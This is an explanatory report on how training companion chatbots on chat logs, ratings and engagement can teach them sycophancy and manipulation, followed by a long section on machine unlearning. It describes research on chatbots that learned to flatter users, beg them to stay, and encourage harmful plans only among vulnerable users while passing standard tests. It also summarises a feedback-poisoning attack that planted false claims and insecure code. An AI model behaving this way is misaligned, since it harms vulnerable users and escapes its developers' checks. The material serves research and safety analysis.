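loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, p₀ is the original model's probability, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Suppose the bad reply is the companion's plea to stay and the good one is a clinician's friendly goodnight. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the goodnight and halves that of the plea, with β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.22. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same log would have made the plea more likely. *TD-DPO* (2026) applies a version of this method to sycophancy in conversations about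 autism care.

This works only if someone labels the pairs correctly. The teenager in a romantic role-play may well prefer the plea, and a hurried reviewer may mistake it for affection. Training on pairs can also lead the model to memorize its training data, a risk that Pappu and colleagues measured.

A company can avoid that risk by using the transcripts only for testing. *DelusionEval* (2026) does this with logs from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. The researchers cut the logs into 677 conversation histories, had current chatbots continue them, and found that the new replies still showed behaviour such as flattery and claims of sentience. A developer could run the same kind of test on every new model without training it on any of those people's words.

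## What a model learns from users' approval and continued use

A model that imitates chat logs copies replies that some chatbot has already given. Training on users' reactions can also teach a model kinds of reply that no log contains, because it makes any reply that scores well more likely. A model can therefore learn to manipulate users even if nobody has given it an example of manipulation.

After a chatbot answers a girl, she taps thumbs-up, asks for a different reply, keeps typing or leaves. The company turns her reaction into a score and trains the chatbot on it, either directly or through a reward model that predicts how users will react.

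A thumbs-up arrives alone, with no second answer to compare it with, so methods that need pairs of answers don't fit. A method called KTO works with single ratings. For each rated reply, the training program pushes down:

loss = 1 − σ( f × β × [ log(p(reply)/p₀(reply)) − z ] )

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z measures how far the model has drifted overall from the original. The other symbols mean the same as in direct preference optimization. With β set to 1 and z at zero, the loss starts at 0.5. Doubling the probability of a reply the girl liked lowers the loss to 0.33, whatever her reason for liking it, and doubling the probability of one she disliked raises the loss to 0.67.

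### Why approval can mislead

People can tell right away whether a reply felt good, but not whether it will have helped them a month later. The girl may well give a thumbs-up to a companion that agrees to keep her self-harm secret and a thumbs-down to one that urges her to tell her mother.

Continued use is even harder to interpret. She may stay because talking helps, because she has nobody else, or because the companion begged her to. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied increased people's activity after saying goodbye by as much as 14-fold, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A company that rewarded continued conversation would count those farewells as successes. (The US Federal Trade Commission once proposed a COPPA limit on using children's data to keep them online, then dropped it.)

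Real ratings show the same problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values, or lead the user to act against those values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations could have severely distorted a user's beliefs, while about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

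Claude is open only to adults, and users who rate replies may not be typical. The researchers measured the potential for harm and mostly couldn't see what happened afterwards. Still, this is good evidence from real users that thumbs-up ratings can favour the wrong reply.

### Chai's reward for staying

Chai, an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, was early in rewarding its chatbots for continued use, and did so openly. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model on up to 24 million replies from the app's logs. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message and bad if the conversation ended. A reply that persuaded a 12-year-old to stop chatting and go to sleep would therefore count as bad.

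Each time a user wrote, the chatbot produced four replies, and the software showed the one that the reward model scored highest. The researchers compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
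| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

With the reward model that produced the longest conversations, the fewest users returned a month later. Conversation length was therefore a poor proxy even for retention, the company's own goal, and neither figure measures whether users were better off.

This system only chose among replies and did not change the chatbot's weights, but Irvine and colleagues planned to use new conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. They also released the anonymised conversations publicly.

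Chai Research has kept the same goal. Its blog called day-30 retention the company's "north star metric" and promised to train the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning. Its *AI Post Training* page says its models are developed by "optimizing for user retention". In a 2025 announcement, the company said that some heavy users could now train characters themselves, and that these characters got nearly twice the engagement of its own.

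Other companion companies disclose less. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trains its chatbot characters, describes the methods behind Character.AI and Replika as opaque.

### Training on hearts

Meta has also published an experiment that trained a chatbot on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that people can put on a reply from Meta AI. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the reward for predicted hearts had a weight of zero, 0.1 or 0.3.

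In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version trained with a low weight on hearts than to the version trained with no weight on them, and 28% more to the version with a high weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness and safety both got worse on the researchers' own tests. The reward model tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model started closing with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often gave hearts as they said goodbye.

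Users put hearts on only about one message in 1,000, so a 28% rise means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, including ones about bonding with the AI. People who are attached to a chatbot may therefore influence its tone far out of proportion to how many of them there are.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

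OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing only the weight given to predicted thumbs ratings can change which reply earns the higher reward. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 7.6 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply does, at 7.2 to 6.4.

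OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it largely measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

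By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let personality or honesty problems block a release even when users like the model, and let some users opt in to early testing.

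The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass tests based on approval. It is weaker evidence that the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the sycophancy, because the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the new reward.

### Vulnerable users as 2% of the population

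GPT-4o flattered so many people that OpenAI noticed within days. A model that behaved badly only with vulnerable people would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on users' ratings can produce such a model, at least with simulated users.

In their "therapy-talk" setting, each conversation opens with a user telling the chatbot about a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 76,800 of these openings, each with a profile of the user. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, wrote the chatbot's replies. The same model also played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down,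 trained the chatbot on them with KTO, and collected new conversations from the retrained chatbot. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

At first, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans. In one case, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to take medicine from work and sell it, and the chatbot called the plan clever.

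The researchers then made most of the users sensible. The vulnerable users' profiles included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rated encouragement highly. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

Even a small group of vulnerable users can affect what a model learns, as some invented ratings show. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement 9 and caution 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and caution 8. A chatbot that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that cautions everyone averages 7.94. One that encourages only the vulnerable users and cautions everyone else averages 8.02. Training for higher ratings favors this last chatbot, even though its advantage is tiny.

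The word "gullible" might have made the targets too easy to spot, so the researchers tried other clues in populations where half the users were vulnerable. In one test, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another test, both groups opened their conversations identically, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. A real companion chatbot's memory notes about a lonely child might contain similar clues.

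Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Adding safety examples to the training.** This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data.
- **Filtering out harmful conversations before training.** GPT-4o-mini judged which ones to drop. This often reduced the harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In a separate setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie that it had made a booking, filtering stopped the lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

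Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, and they showed no difference for the chatbot trained on a group of users of whom 2% were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved some test scores but didn't fix the behaviour. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, so the reasoning could easily mislead someone who relied on it.

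The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers decided how vulnerable users would rate replies, so it shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many do. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the vulnerable group shrank to 2% of users. That is still about 13 times the share of weekly ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Companion apps probably have a higher share of such users than ChatGPT.

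The models were also small by current standards, although training on ratings made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights behave harmfully too. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't clearly increase the harm. The researchers expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

The researchers didn't try the experiment on real people because of the cost and the ethics. They pointed to a study published around the same time, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is a later work on measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable people. But nobody appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with real users, so it remains a serious warning but doesn't measure how any commercial chatbot behaves.

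### A few users can change the model for everyone

In therapy-talk, the harm affected only the users whose ratings had rewarded it, but ratings can also change what other users see. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could only write ordinary messages and vote on the replies. A few hundred of these interactions could teach a model with 7 billion weights to make false claims about an invented animal, spread false financial news or write insecure code. The model did this even in conversations very different from the attacker's, and its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

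The two results probably differ because of the other users. In therapy-talk, sensible users voted against the harmful replies, whereas other users had no reason to vote on an imaginary animal.

An attack like this would be harder on a large commercial chatbot. In one experiment, the attacker supplied 10% of 2,000 training examples, a share that no single user of ChatGPT could approach. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, in which case a chatbot's size would protect it less.

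A lonely teenager's sincere votes enter training in the same way as an attacker's. If a few hundred devoted users of a small companion app all reward declarations of love, the app may start declaring love to new users. This is plausible, but no published experiment seems to have tested it.

### From one model to the next

Each model's replies affect what users write and which replies they reward. Those reactions help train the next model, and users then react to that model's replies.

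Meta has measured part of this loop with real users. Between January 2024 and April 2025, it built 15 versions of the model behind its characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, it tested each of the eight new versions for a week against the model then in use. Seven increased both how often people chatted and how much, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Training on conversations with the latest model also produced 10.6% more chatting per active user than training on older conversations. That gives a company a commercial reason to keep collecting new chats.

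Nie and colleagues also found that a model's habit can grow even when training doesn't reward it. They hid emojis from the reward model, so a reply couldn't score better for having them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of the earlier messages in each conversation and exaggerated it. A habit of pleading with users to stay might grow in the same way, though nobody has shown that it does.

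The loop can also correct mistakes. The reward model gave Meta's twelfth version much higher scores on users' conversations, but active users chatted 2.9% less with it. Meta noticed and trained later versions more cautiously. But this only works for mistakes that reduce engagement. If a reply harms a child but keeps her chatting, the engagement figures won't reveal the harm.

No one knows whether harm builds up from one real model to the next. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, harm grew over successive rounds of training. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't determine why. The people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

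### Better signals

Companies can break this loop by choosing what they reward. The usual proposals are to use expert judgement, test for sycophancy, and measure long-term wellbeing instead of momentary approval.

Meta has partly replaced users' approval as a training reward. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so rewarding those ratings reproduced the problem OpenAI had described. They therefore made trained reviewers' judgements the main reward, and used predicted thumbs ratings and continued chatting only to help select training examples. Another advantage of reviewers is that a model usually has no information about them, so it can't adapt to their weaknesses.

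Meta's reviewers ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also counted a drop in "preachy" replies, from about 25% to under 18%, as progress. Fewer such replies may be welcome in most conversations, but a reply that urges a girl to tell an adult about her self-harm could easily sound preachy. Meta does run safety checks on conversations and new models, but the main measures it lists don't include users' wellbeing.

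Even giving reviewers better instructions may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. OpenAI's work with clinicians is still the best evidence for expert judgement, but it measured the quality of the answers and doesn't show what happened to the people who received them.

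A sycophancy test would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, because the change affected so many conversations. Such a test might well miss a model that targets 2% of users, unless the test includes the cues that trigger the behaviour. Developers can include such cues by giving the model invented memory notes about lonely or dependent users, or by having it continue real conversations that went wrong, as in *DelusionEval*.

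Long-term measures are the most appealing of the three proposals but have the least evidence behind them. Han and colleagues warned that retention is hard to predict from individual replies. Retention is also a poor measure of wellbeing, since a child who depends on her companion chatbot will come back every night. Even what OpenAI calls "long-term satisfaction" could be high for someone who has stopped seeing friends. Developers could measure wellbeing better by following users for months, asking about their sleep, mood and friendships, and comparing users randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot. No large company appears to have trained a chatbot on such a measure and shown that vulnerable users did better.

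As a simpler step, a company could already ignore ratings and return visits from under-18 accounts and from any conversation that its classifiers flag for distress, and have clinicians judge the model's replies to these users instead. This would not cover users whom the software fails to identify.

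## Whether a conversation can be removed from a trained model

Suppose the 12-year-old's mother finds the companion app, reads the conversations and asks the company to delete them. By then the company may already have trained a model on them. If the company replies that it has "deleted the data", that could mean any of four things.

### Four acts that go by the name of deletion

**Erasing the stored log** removes the girl's messages from the company's database. Nobody can then leak them from there or train on them again, but the existing model does not change. Parts of the log can also survive in the chatbot's memory notes. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an audit in which researchers planted invented secrets in 50 chat histories and then deleted the original messages. The chatbots still revealed some of the secrets,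 because summaries in their memory repeated them. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the leakage, which fell to zero only when the researchers wiped or blanked them out.

**Leaving the log out of future training** can protect the girl from the next model, but it doesn't change the current one. It takes little effort and works well if the company trains the next model from scratch. If the next model starts from the current weights or is trained on the current model's answers, some of the log's influence may carry over.

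**Blocking outputs** means adding a filter that checks replies for the girl's details, or training the model to refuse questions about her. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a filter may need to keep the information it hides. To stop the chatbot from connecting the girl with her school and her self-harm, the company might have to keep a list of names and schools that includes hers. The filter could still miss a paraphrase, or block harmless replies about someone with the same name.

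**Changing the weights**, which researchers call unlearning, is meant to make the model behave as if the company had never trained it on the log. It is the only one of these acts that affects what the current model has already learned, and it is the hardest to carry out and to check.

Many researchers also use "unlearning" to mean blocking a model's outputs. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), Yoon, Jun and No argue that the word should refer only to methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data. They would call the other methods suppression, editing or alignment. The difference matters to the mother because suppression can leave her daughter's sentences in the weights.

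### Exact unlearning and SISA

Let D be all the training data and F the girl's log. Unlearning is exact if:

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

The formula compares distributions because training is partly random. The program shuffles the examples, for instance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The distribution of possible unlearned models therefore has to match the distribution of models retrained without the log, but an unlearned model doesn't have to match any particular retrained one. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions, which researchers often measure with the parameters ε and δ from differential privacy.

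The obvious exact method is to retrain the whole model without the log, which costs far too much to repeat for every request. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper one called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It works like this:

1. Divide the training data into shards, and put each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without letting the models exchange anything.
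3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save the model's weights before each new slice.
4. Combine the models' predictions into one answer, for example by majority vote.

When the mother's request arrives, the company finds the slice that contains the log, goes back to the weights it saved just before that slice, and retrains that model from there without the log. The other models were not trained on the log, so they can stay as they are.

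With 20 shards, one request costs about a twentieth of a full retraining. The slices reduce this further, by up to a third on average. But the savings shrink quickly when the company handles many requests together. If K requests fall at random among S shards, the expected number of shards that need retraining is:

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K]

For 60 requests and 20 shards, an average of 19.1 shards would need retraining, or about 95% of a full retraining. Handling the same requests one at a time would take the equivalent of three full retrainings, because each request would require retraining one of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the speed advantage disappeared at about three requests per shard.

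There is evidence that people ask for the deletion of about one record in a million. At that rate, a chatbot company with a billion stored conversations would get 1,000 requests. If it split the conversations into 20 shards and trained a separate model on each, that would be enough requests to affect all 20. To average fewer than three requests per shard, it would need more than 330 shards, and each model would then learn from less than a third of a percent of the data.

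Models trained on small shards are less accurate, especially on hard tasks. On shopping records, SISA handled eight deletion requests 4.6 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of photos with the right category among the model's top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points.

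Developers don't normally build large language models this way because the models get much of their ability from learning from all the data together. Twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the data would probably write worse, and the company would have to run all of them for every reply. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls SISA's overhead "prohibitive" at this scale. Bogen and colleagues note that a company also can't convert an existing model to SISA, because the method depends on how the original training was done.

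A compromise that looks more practical is to use shards only for later training, as Bourtoule and colleagues did with a model already trained on public images. With ten shards, this cut the loss of accuracy on another image task to about four points. A chatbot company could similarly keep users' conversations out of pretraining and use them only in small, separately trained components that it can replace. It could also put everyone likely to ask for deletion into the same few shards, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest, to reduce retraining. But if a company can tell which conversations probably come from children, it would do better to leave them out of training altogether.

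### The main approximate methods

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead of retraining it. They differ in what they tell the training program to optimize.

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards. It raises the loss on the girl's log, which makes the log less probable. The trouble is that the loss can rise forever, so the program can go on damaging weights that the model needs for everything else. In *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a comparison of methods for models that handle images and text, gradient ascent reduced the scores on six of seven general tests to zero. Developers therefore usually add a second term, so that the program pushes down:

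−(loss on the text to forget) + λ × (loss on the text to keep)

Here λ is the weight given to the text to keep. In the same comparison, scores stayed close to the original model's with a version of this method called gradient difference.

**Negative preference optimization**, or NPO, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced, uses only the "bad reply" half of direct preference optimization. For each text to forget, the program pushes down:

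loss = (2/β) × log( 1 + (p/p₀)^β )

As before, p is the text's probability under the model in training and p₀ its probability under the original. The push weakens as p falls. With β set to 1, it starts as strong as gradient ascent's, then drops to 18% of that strength when the text is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 2% when it is a hundredth as probable. This makes NPO much less likely to wreck the model. Xu and colleagues report that, on invented biographies, NPO balanced forgetting and general ability better than gradient ascent did.

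**Representation-based methods** change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The best-known one, RMU, pushes the activations for the text to be forgotten towards a fixed random pattern and keeps those for other text near their original values. Questions about the girl would then produce something like noise in the activations. Xu and colleagues report that RMU made a model much worse at answering questions about dangerous biology and computer attacks while mostly preserving its general knowledge.

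None of these formulas directly rewards the model for resembling one that was never trained on the girl's log. Such a model would treat her name like any other unfamiliar name. If a model instead assigns her name an unusually low probability, or produces nonsense whenever someone mentions it, that behavior could reveal that she was in the data.

### Results on TOFU and MUSE

Researchers can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one only when the models are small enough to retrain. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison possible with 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on them. Unlearning methods then have to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors while preserving its knowledge of the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts.

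The main measure starts from a ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the correct answer, reworded

If a model gives the reworded correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.25, so the model evidently retains some information about the author. The ratio should usually be nearer 1 for a model that was never trained on that information. A statistical test then compares the ratios with those of a model trained without these authors. The result, called forget quality, is close to 1 if the test finds little difference between the two sets of ratios. Rewording the answer helps detect a model that no longer reproduces the original sentence but still retains the fact.

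Maini and colleagues first tried four unlearning methods, and none was effective. Progress was quick on the easiest version of their test, where *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99. But that version removes only two invented people, with 40 short answers between them. *TULIP* (2026) found that the scores of NPO and a simpler variant, SimNPO, dropped sharply on reworded questions. Its own method, which changes the layers where the model's knowledge of an answer becomes detectable, withstood the rewording.

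MUSE is closer to the girl's case because it uses long passages, from BBC News and the Harry Potter books. It measures whether a model still reproduces the passages, whether it retains the information in them, and whether someone can tell that they were in the training data. It also tests whether the model remains generally useful and how well removal works for large amounts of text and repeated requests. *MUSE* (2024) uses the example of a patient's medical record to explain two ways a model can fail the privacy test. A loss on the record that stays too low is a sign that the model trained on it, and so is an abnormally high loss.

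*GROM* (2026) reports some of that year's best results on MUSE, using a method that changes the weights in one step, without repeated fine-tuning. On the news passages, the method scored 55.9 overall, against 49.8 for SimNPO. Its privacy score was −3.8, close to a retrained model's score of zero, while NPO and gradient difference scored above 100. However, *EvoMU* (2026) warns that this privacy measure can vary a lot from one sample of text to another.

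How unlearning methods rank also depends on how success is measured. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU in which SimNPO beat RMU on a combined score for memorization, privacy and usefulness, although RMU suppressed the memorized text more. When the score excluded privacy, gradient difference moved ahead. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a top-ranked method that does badly on what the girl's mother cares about.

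These benchmarks use news articles, novels and invented authors. A chat log is messier because it mixes facts that only the girl could have supplied with phrases that thousands of other children type.

### How removed text can come back

Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, by storing each weight with fewer digits. This can undo unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) explains that unlearning often changes the weights so little that rounding erases the change. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and compression rounds both numbers to 0.3. The compressed weight is then the same as it would have been without unlearning. If this happens throughout the model, the forgotten text can return without anyone trying to recover it.

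Newer methods resist this better but not perfectly. TULIP withstood compression to 8 bits per weight but weakened at 4 bits, where each weight can take only 16 values. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept word-for-word recall of the news passages low after 4-bit compression, but the score for knowledge of their contents rose from about 19 to 29 out of 100. The knowledge score fell for the Harry Potter books.

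Further training can also bring text back. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a little fine-tuning revealed knowledge that had seemed gone. Chatbot companies fine-tune their models often, so a test right after unlearning is weak evidence of how the version people use six months later will behave.

*RepSelect* (2026) reports that year's strongest result on this point. After its method removed knowledge of dangerous biology from a model with 8 billion weights, neither compressing the model nor training it on harmless text raised the probability of the correct answers by more than 0.1 points. Training on closely related material remained the stronger attack. The result is encouraging, but it concerns removing a whole subject rather than one person's private messages.

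### When removal works and someone is still exposed

Even a full retraining without the girl's log wouldn't guarantee that the model never says something true and private about her. Bogen and colleagues explain that a model can produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They add that an image model trained without any unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw him, because its data included holiday photos from Disney World.

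Their health example fits the girl even better. In it, someone gives the model a few facts about a person whose records the company has removed, and the model infers that person's illness from what it learned about similar people. A classmate could likewise describe the girl, mention the long sleeves she wears in summer, and be told that she may be harming herself. The model would be guessing from other people's data, so deleting hers could not prevent it. Having the model refuse such questions would help, but that is a way of blocking outputs.

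Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing data and controlling outputs are separate goals, and that neither can replace the other. They also warn that pursuing either can cause unintended damage, and that neither controls what people do with a model's answers. They want policymakers to treat unlearning as an imperfect best effort and judge it by what a particular law or remedy is supposed to achieve.

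Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into encyclopedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. They gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again, and repeated the same prompts. The new model didn't produce the deleted addresses, but it revealed others that the first model had not. Addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of removal.

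Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check that this wasn't luck, the researchers trained five more models on the full data. The models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses than any of these five. The newly exposed addresses had been almost memorized from the start, and removing the most strongly memorized ones exposed them.

So if another family gets its child's log removed, the retrained model might start to reveal the girl's log. This is a reason to test the whole model again after every removal, not to refuse the other family, since training on more personal data is worse still. When Borkar and colleagues kept adding email addresses, the number they could extract from the first tenth of the data rose more than sevenfold. The main experiment used a small, old model and only email addresses, and the researchers didn't test approximate unlearning.

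The researchers also found that some addresses a model didn't output at first came out later, after it had trained on similar ones. When they removed the later text with overlapping names, all but ten of the 177 such cases disappeared. A company could therefore test its model for the girl's name today and find nothing, but fine-tuning next month on data about another child with the same first name could change the result.

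### Copies, proof and descendant models

All these methods require a complete list of what to remove. The girl's list could be long. One conversation may have become a dozen overlapping training examples. A contractor may have rewritten one of the replies. A friend may have pasted her messages into another chat to ask for advice. The company may also have unlinked some of these copies from her account.

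Deciding what belongs on the list is also hard. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photos should cover family pictures or pictures with that person in the background. If the friend's conversation is mostly about the friend, the company has to either leave the girl's story in or delete a conversation the friend might want it to keep.

Removal requests also keep arriving, and according to Xu and colleagues, later rounds of unlearning can undo earlier ones, so a company has to keep testing whether the conversations it already removed are still gone. It also has to check who is making each request, because attackers can craft removal requests that weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful questions.

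Proving that the log has been removed is even harder. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that two models trained on different data can have the same weights, so inspecting the weights can't show whether the log was used. Maini and colleagues cite a result that in some cases nobody can verify unlearning, even with a record of the whole training run. Tests can show that particular prompts no longer work, but not that every possible prompt will fail, and membership inference is too unreliable to settle the matter. The mother would learn more from an independent auditor who checked that the company had followed a sound procedure and that the log was absent from the retraining data.

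Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) note in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that if a model hasn't memorized an example and the example has had little effect on anything else, the correct way to remove its influence is to leave the model alone. A model retrained without the example would be practically the same. A company may therefore be honest when it answers a removal request with "We tested the model and changed nothing", but it could give the same answer if it had ignored the request.

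The company may already have used the first model to build others. In distillation, a developer trains a second, usually smaller model on the first one's answers. Unlearning in the first model doesn't change the second. If those answers never mentioned the girl, the second model probably can't produce her name, although it may have learned the companion's manner. But if one of them repeated her story, the second model's training data contains a copy that searching the original logs won't find.

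To deal with this, a company would need a record of which data and earlier models each model came from. It could then retrain the descendants or apply unlearning to each one. It can't do either to models that other companies trained on its chatbot's answers, or to open weights that people have downloaded. It can ask those people to delete their copies, but as Xu and colleagues note, an outsider's promise to do so doesn't prove that the data is gone. No published experiment seems to have tracked a single private conversation through distillation to see how much of it survives.

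### Learned behaviour such as sycophancy

Even if the company removes the girl's log perfectly, the model will almost certainly keep flattering unhappy children, because it also learned to do this from thousands of other logs.

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining" from "unlearning". Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, so the result is compared with a model trained on everything else. Unlearning, in their stricter sense, removes a whole behaviour, so the result is compared with a model trained without any example of that behaviour. In their illustration, a model that has learned to recognize shapes still recognizes circles after two are removed from its training data, because plenty remain, but if one of the few stars is removed, it may no longer recognize that star. The girl's surname is like the star because few examples contain it, and the companion's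 flattery is like the circles because many do.

A developer could collect a few hundred flattering replies and use them to try to remove flattery from the model. The method would have to generalize beyond those examples, and methods built for untraining may not. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods failed "catastrophically" when researchers had found only some of the corrupted training data.

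An ability can be removed from a trained model in at least some cases. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that removed a fifth of the software tools a model had learned to use. The model's score on those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score on the others stayed at about 73. But sycophancy is not as clearly defined as a tool, because it overlaps with kindness, and someone has to decide how much reassurance a frightened child should get. Yoon and colleagues would call that a question of policy, with no correct retrained model to compare against.

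Training on better replies is therefore a more natural remedy for sycophancy than unlearning. Going back to an older model can also work. OpenAI fixed the sycophantic GPT-4o update this way, by restoring weights from before the harmful training, much as SISA restarts from a saved checkpoint. Rolling back fails if the behaviour built up slowly over many versions, since every saved model may then have some of it.

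A model can also keep a skill after a company stops it from repeating the data it learned the skill from. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on someone's mathematical solutions without permission. The model may refuse to repeat the solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them. Similarly, a companion app trained on children's late-night conversations could block every child's name and still be better at keeping children awake. This is one reason a court might order a company to destroy a model rather than filter its outputs.

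### Where unlearning may be good enough

The mother most fears that a stranger will get the chatbot to reveal her daughter's name, school and self-harm. The strongest argument for approximate unlearning is that preventing this means removing only a few facts. Maini and colleagues were optimistic about people who appear only a few times in the training data, because a model should be able to lose facts about them without much damage to anything else. Most children appear that rarely, while Harry Potter appears often.

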